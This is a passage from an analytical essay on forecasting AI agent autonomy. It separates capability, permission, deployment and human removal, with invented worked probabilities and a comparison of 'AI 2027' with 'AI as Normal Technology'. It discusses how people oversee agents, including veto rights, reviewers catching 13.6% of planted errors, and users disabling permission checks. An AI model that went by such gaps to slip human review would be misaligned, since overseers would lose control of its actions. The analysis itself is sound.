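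In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The projects it succeeded on were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a very large improvement in capability in thirteen months, but the test does not measure how many people a freelance business would need.

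Before the agent started, somebody had already found the client, agreed the price and written a brief with everything necessary. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The agent also submits its work only once, so it never has to respond to a client who wants changes. Mazeika and colleagues note that even an agent scoring 100% might do worse than people at the kinds of work the index excludes.

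A business using the agent would also need someone to identify the failures. Suppose it has 100 projects that would each take a freelancer 28.9 hours, the average in the index. If it sent the agent's work straight to clients, about 59 would receive unacceptable work. If a person instead spent 11.4 minutes checking each project and a freelancer redid the failures from scratch, the work would take people about 1,720 hours instead of 2,890, a saving of 40%. The saving could be smaller, because the agent may fail more often on long projects and the reviewer would have no finished example for comparison. It could be larger if a freelancer could repair some of the failed work.

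### What the figures leave out

The table shows what is public about how people are involved in each setting. In all of them, people can do their part remotely.

| Setting | People's main task | Frequency of input | Agents per person | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with manual approval | Approving actions and answering questions | Up to every action | Not published | Must approve |
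| Claude Code in auto mode | Setting tasks and answering questions | Not published separately | Not published | Can interrupt |
| Businesses' own agents | Varies | Visible in at most 73% of actions | Not published | Varies |
| Anthropic's research | Directing, supervising and reviewing | Not published | Not published | Can direct the work; software screens each action |
| OpenAI's research | Setting priorities and judging results | Not published | Often several | Decide whether to scale, pause or release |
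| Remote Labor Index | Writing the brief and judging the result | Before and after the run | Does not apply | Accept or reject |

The column for agents per person is nearly empty. Dividing Anthropic's 30,000 agents by its number of researchers would give an average, but not the fan-out, which is the number of agents one person can manage at once. Companies could help others estimate fan-out by publishing how long agents run between requests and how long people take to answer each one. They could also report interventions per hour of agent work, since a figure per session or per turn changes with the length of the session or turn.

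Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. A manager who reads an agent's report and acts on it may leave no trace in the agent's records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks how researchers divide their time and compares agent use with labour costs. These measures may reveal some of the work that transcripts miss.

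The most important missing figure is the share of an agent's real mistakes that people catch before the mistakes cause harm. It can't be calculated from records of approvals and interruptions, because those leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Planting known errors in ordinary work would give an estimate, as Anthropic's experiment did for testers in a practice environment. Similar tests in accounting, law or medicine would show whether reviewers there catch more than the testers' 13.6%.

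## How should a forecast of AI agent autonomy be made?

A forecast that AI agents will "work autonomously by 2029" is as ambiguous as one about "driverless" cars. Before estimating a probability, a forecaster has to specify what the agent will do, what people will do and how to check the outcome.

### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

A large survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks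 and by 2116 for occupations.

The forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Researchers gave similarly distant dates in 2016 and 2022, so the result was not a fluke of one survey. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the 2016 answers as 45 years for tasks and 120 for occupations.

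Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those answering about occupations may have allowed for a catastrophe. They also had to consider lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace people.

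Only the last explanation involves a removal lag, so the 69 years are not an estimate of how long people will keep jobs that machines can do, though they are easily misread as one. A new survey could distinguish between the explanations by randomly varying the instruction about disruption and the list of occupations.

Even how researchers were asked for a date made a large difference. Half were given probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put a 50% chance for tasks 17 years away. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away.

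The dates are now mostly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The researchers also gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026.

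In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of the tasks people are paid to do could feasibly be automated, avoiding terms such as "human-level AI". They pointed out that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The median answer was 21.5% at the time of the survey, with a forecast of 60% in ten years. This wording is clearer for a capability forecast, but forecasting the lawyer's future role requires a separate question.

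### Six steps

A forecaster can keep the two kinds of prediction apart by working in this order:

1. Name the task and the setting.
2. Describe the human role now and the role in the forecast: where people are, what they do, how often, for how many agents and with what authority.
3. Estimate capability, permission, deployment and removal separately.
4. Choose reference classes.
5. Adjust for the ways in which the new case differs from them.
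6. State what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much.

In an invented example, AI agents prepare payments for suppliers' invoices at the 100 largest British companies, and an office employee must currently approve each payment. The forecaster wants to know whether most of these companies will have dropped this requirement by the end of 2029.

Capability here means that an agent makes costly mistakes no more often than the staff would. An average success rate is not enough to establish that. An agent that handles 100,000 invoices a year and gets 99% of them right still makes 1,000 mistakes. If all the mistakes involve one supplier with unusual paperwork, the company can send that supplier's invoices to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If they are scattered at random, someone would have to check every invoice to find them. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at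 Harvard, a paper co-written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy for this kind of reason.

Permission depends on the law, auditors, banks and insurers. Deployment means companies use the agent for this work. Removal means the employee stops approving each payment, which a company will probably allow only once the approvals cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

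For removal, the forecaster might use two reference classes. In lifts and telephone exchanges, most staff stayed for at least 15 years after a machine could do the work, which might suggest a 20% chance that routine approval will end by 2029. Programming agents changed much faster. Within two years of releasing Claude Code, Anthropic replaced routine approval with software checks as the default for many users, which might suggest an 80% chance. Weighting the two classes equally gives 50%.

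The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for differences between this case and the past ones. A payment is harder to undo than a change to a computer program, so the forecaster might subtract ten percentage points. Unlike the owner of an old lift, the company does not have to rebuild anything, so the forecaster might add ten. The estimate stays at 50%, but a critic can now dispute one adjustment without rejecting the whole forecast. The choice of reference class matters far more than either adjustment, since it could move the estimate anywhere from 20% to 80%. The forecaster should therefore choose the classes before working out what they imply.

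### Three questions instead of one

The question "Will agents work autonomously by 2029?" can now become three, which a researcher could answer from the companies' records for December 2029.

| What it measures | Question | Rules to settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human inputs | In at least half of the companies, will the typical agent run for eight hours or more between inputs from a person? | Approvals, corrections and answers count as inputs; starting another invoice does not end a run |
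| Agents per person | In at least half of the companies, will each person on duty look after 20 or more agents? | Count only agents running at the same time; also record human hours per 1,000 invoices |
| Power to veto | In at least half of the companies that use agents, will a person be able to stop any payment above £10,000? | The person must see the invoice and have at least ten minutes before the money leaves |

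The answer to all three questions could be yes. Agents would then run all day in large groups while a person could still stop any big payment, and it would no longer matter whether this was called autonomy.

The rules in the last column prevent some misleading answers. If each invoice counted as a separate run, a fast agent would appear to need constant attention because it finished each one in seconds. A company could also reach 20 agents per person by dividing one agent's work among 20 copies, but its human hours per 1,000 invoices would not change. The ten-minute rule excludes a veto that nobody would have time to use. A company with no agents counts as a "no" for the first two questions and is excluded from the third.

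Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues write in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that a forecast is usually valuable only if its target is well specified and "unambiguously evaluable." The hardest part may be getting the records. Waymo treated the rate of requests from its cars as a trade secret, and the companies in this example might do the same with their agents. A question that depends on private data needs an agreed source before anyone forecasts it, or it may never be answered.

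### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that an agent will be capable of the invoice work by the end of 2029. If one is, there is a 60% chance that it will be permitted to pay without a person's approval. If it is, there is a 50% chance that most of the companies will use it without routine approval, a figure that covers both deployment and removal. These probabilities are invented. The chance that all three things happen is

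0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

The same numbers also give the chance of every other outcome.

| Outcome at the end of 2029 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No agent is capable | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 |
| An agent is capable but not permitted | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| An agent is permitted, but most companies do not use it or still approve payments routinely | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Most companies use an agent without routine approval | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.24 |

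Someone who mistook the capability forecast for a role forecast would have answered 80% instead of 24%. The forecaster can also use the table to check whether the numbers are believable. Its most likely outcome is a capable agent without permission, and a forecaster who finds that implausible should raise the 60%.

The forecaster can also say in advance what would change the estimate. If insurers began covering agents' mistakes, the chance of permission might rise to 80% and the result to 32%. If hardly any of the companies had dropped routine approval by the end of 2027, the last figure might fall from 50% to 30%, and the result to about 14%.

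### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

A common objection to splitting a forecast into stages is that enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of 35%. That result is correct if the 90% figures are correct, but forecasters can underestimate them in several ways.

One mistake is to forget that each stage depends on the earlier ones having happened. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, with these chances in each case.

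| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Permitted, if capable | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No routine approval, if permitted | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.072 | 0.316 |

The true chance is about 32%, the average in the bottom row. Multiplying the three averages gives only 24% because it ignores how success at one step changes the chances of the next. A capable agent would be evidence of fast progress, so the later chances should rise to 65% for permission and 61% for the end of routine approval. To check for this mistake, the forecaster can imagine learning in 2029 that a capable agent exists, and then estimate the chance of permission again.

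The list may also leave out the possibility that employees stop checking payments without anyone's permission, much as some programmers turn off Claude Code's permission checks. If most of the companies ended up working this way in a tenth of the cases where an agent was capable but not permitted, the total would rise from 24% to about 27%.

Dividing a stage can lower the result too. The 50% in the example might combine an 80% chance of deployment and a 62.5% chance of removal after that. A forecaster who considers them separately might choose 80% and 50%, which look just as reasonable. The total would then fall from 24% to 19%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new. A forecaster who estimates the stage both whole and in parts will see the inconsistency.

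It also helps to estimate the final outcome directly before working through the stages. If the direct estimate is 50% and the product of the stage probabilities is 24%, at least one of them is wrong, but only a record of many forecasts can show which. If outcomes that a forecaster gave about a 24% chance happen 40% of the time, the method is biased downwards.

Avoiding multiplication is also risky, because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledges this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is useful even if that future is unlikely.

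### Two forecasts that disagree

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in which they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades.

*AI 2027* is unusually explicit about what people will do. In January 2027, every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs. By March an AI can do all the coding, but the company keeps its engineers because they have the skills to manage it. In June most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully, although removing everyone would still slow research by half. By September people can barely follow the work, and they relate to the AIs much as a board of directors relates to a company.

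The scenario gives the task and the date, but not how often people intervene, what they can veto or how many agents each of them handles. For example, it has 250,000 copies of one AI working in June but doesn't specify how many people direct them. Researchers who run several agents at once already work much like those in the scenario's January 2027. Its much bolder claim about June has not yet been tested.

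The authors called 2027 the most likely single year for their scenario, but their median dates were later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from late 2025, gives their medians for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, while Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

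The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported a move back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A chart by the forecasting company FutureSearch shows a similar reversal for a slightly different milestone. Swings of this size affect a staged forecast less than a simple one. If good news about capability raised the 80% in the invoice example to 90%, the final probability would rise only from 24% to 27%.

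An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company could still have good reason to keep its engineers, so this milestone doesn't forecast their role, though it is easy to read that way. Suppose the engineers alone could produce one unit of work, the AIs alone two, and both together 20. The company would pass the milestone because the AIs alone produce more than the engineers alone, but laying off the engineers would cut its output by 90%.

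In its next update, the AI Futures Project separated capability from permission. It acknowledged that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government action to slow AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed the dates did not. From then on, its forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. A forecaster interested in software engineers' jobs could use this estimate for the capability stage, but would still have to estimate the other stages.

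Permission could matter a great deal. Rodriguez and Cox describe a later scenario from the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, but it implies that the team thinks a political decision could delay superintelligence by many years.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on what happens after a machine becomes capable. Narayanan's slides on their essay *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. In the newsletter of the same name, they argue that the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because organisations and laws take time to change. They expect people to spend much of their time controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

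Their forecast is harder to score. They expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but don't say what would count as a difference, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. In the joint statement they predict that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which nobody can check until the 2070s. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it partly expresses a wish, as Mabus's statement about the last crewed fighter did.

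| Step | *AI 2027* and later updates | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mainly one leading AI company | The whole economy |
| Capability | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder, as of April 2026 | No date |
| Permission | Set aside since mid-2026 | One of the main limits on speed |
| Deployment | Immediate inside the company | Gradual, industry by industry |
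| People's role | Managers of AIs, then onlookers | Controlling AI and deciding how to use it |

The first row explains part of the disagreement. Researchers at an AI company could become onlookers while accountants elsewhere kept approving payments, which would make both forecasts partly right. But the two teams also disagree about what would happen next. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team says its biggest disagreement is over whether AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relies on. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the technology.

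Narayanan has since stated more clearly what would count against this view. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he calls the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. That forecast about removal could be tested by checking whether an AI company that had automated its own research kept its staff, and whether its customers kept theirs.

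The two teams disagree less about the next few years than their papers' titles imply. In the joint statement, both expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most jobs in early 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. They also expected that AI would not be able to "independently discover new science" by then. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had solved the fluid-flow problem. If mathematics counts as science, this prediction may already have failed. The word "independently" doesn't specify how much the people who set the agents to work could contribute.

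### Do such corrections make forecasts more accurate?

There is no direct evidence that this procedure makes forecasts of people's roles more accurate. It prevents some errors of logic, such as predicting that occupations will be automated later than the tasks they consist of, but a consistent forecast can still be wrong.

Some evidence supports choosing a precise target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount in their 2020 research agenda that a 1995 textbook extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that one would overtake Kasparov in 1997. They suggest that most other AI forecasts did worse because their targets were less specific. But this is a single success, chosen in hindsight, and it concerned what a machine could do. Twelve experts who rated research topics for the agenda ranked the evaluation of past forecasts among the highest priorities.

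Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the world in 2026 supports treating capability and social effects separately. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which he conceded. Wise also found that the effects of machines are harder to predict than the machines themselves. Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, and this account of his record comes from his rivals, but it is still a reason to trust the dates in *AI 2027* more than its account of what people will be doing.

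Lifland's adjustments are a more direct example of correcting a forecast. In 2025 his team's model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in December 2028. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and in 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. The milestone had not arrived, so he was judging his correction against his own newer forecast rather than an outcome.

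The AI Futures Project was also somewhat encouraged that three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave similar dates. The estimates used the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. But the same few people chose the assumptions for all three, and they accept that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. In the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues, having people write down the weaknesses of their own case brought the two sides' predictions much closer together, but this, like the similar dates, is evidence of agreement rather than accuracy.

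A proper test would randomly assign forecasters either to follow the six steps or to use their own method, then score their forecasts once the outcomes were known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the companies in the invoice example still required routine approval in 2029, the forecaster who said 24% would score 0.24², or about 0.06, and one who said 80% would score 0.64. If the companies had dropped it, the scores would be about 0.58 and 0.04.

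One result like this could easily be luck, so the test would need many questions. They would also have to cover different industries and countries. If they were all about similar agents, a single surprise in AI progress could determine every answer, and a hundred questions might provide little more evidence than one.
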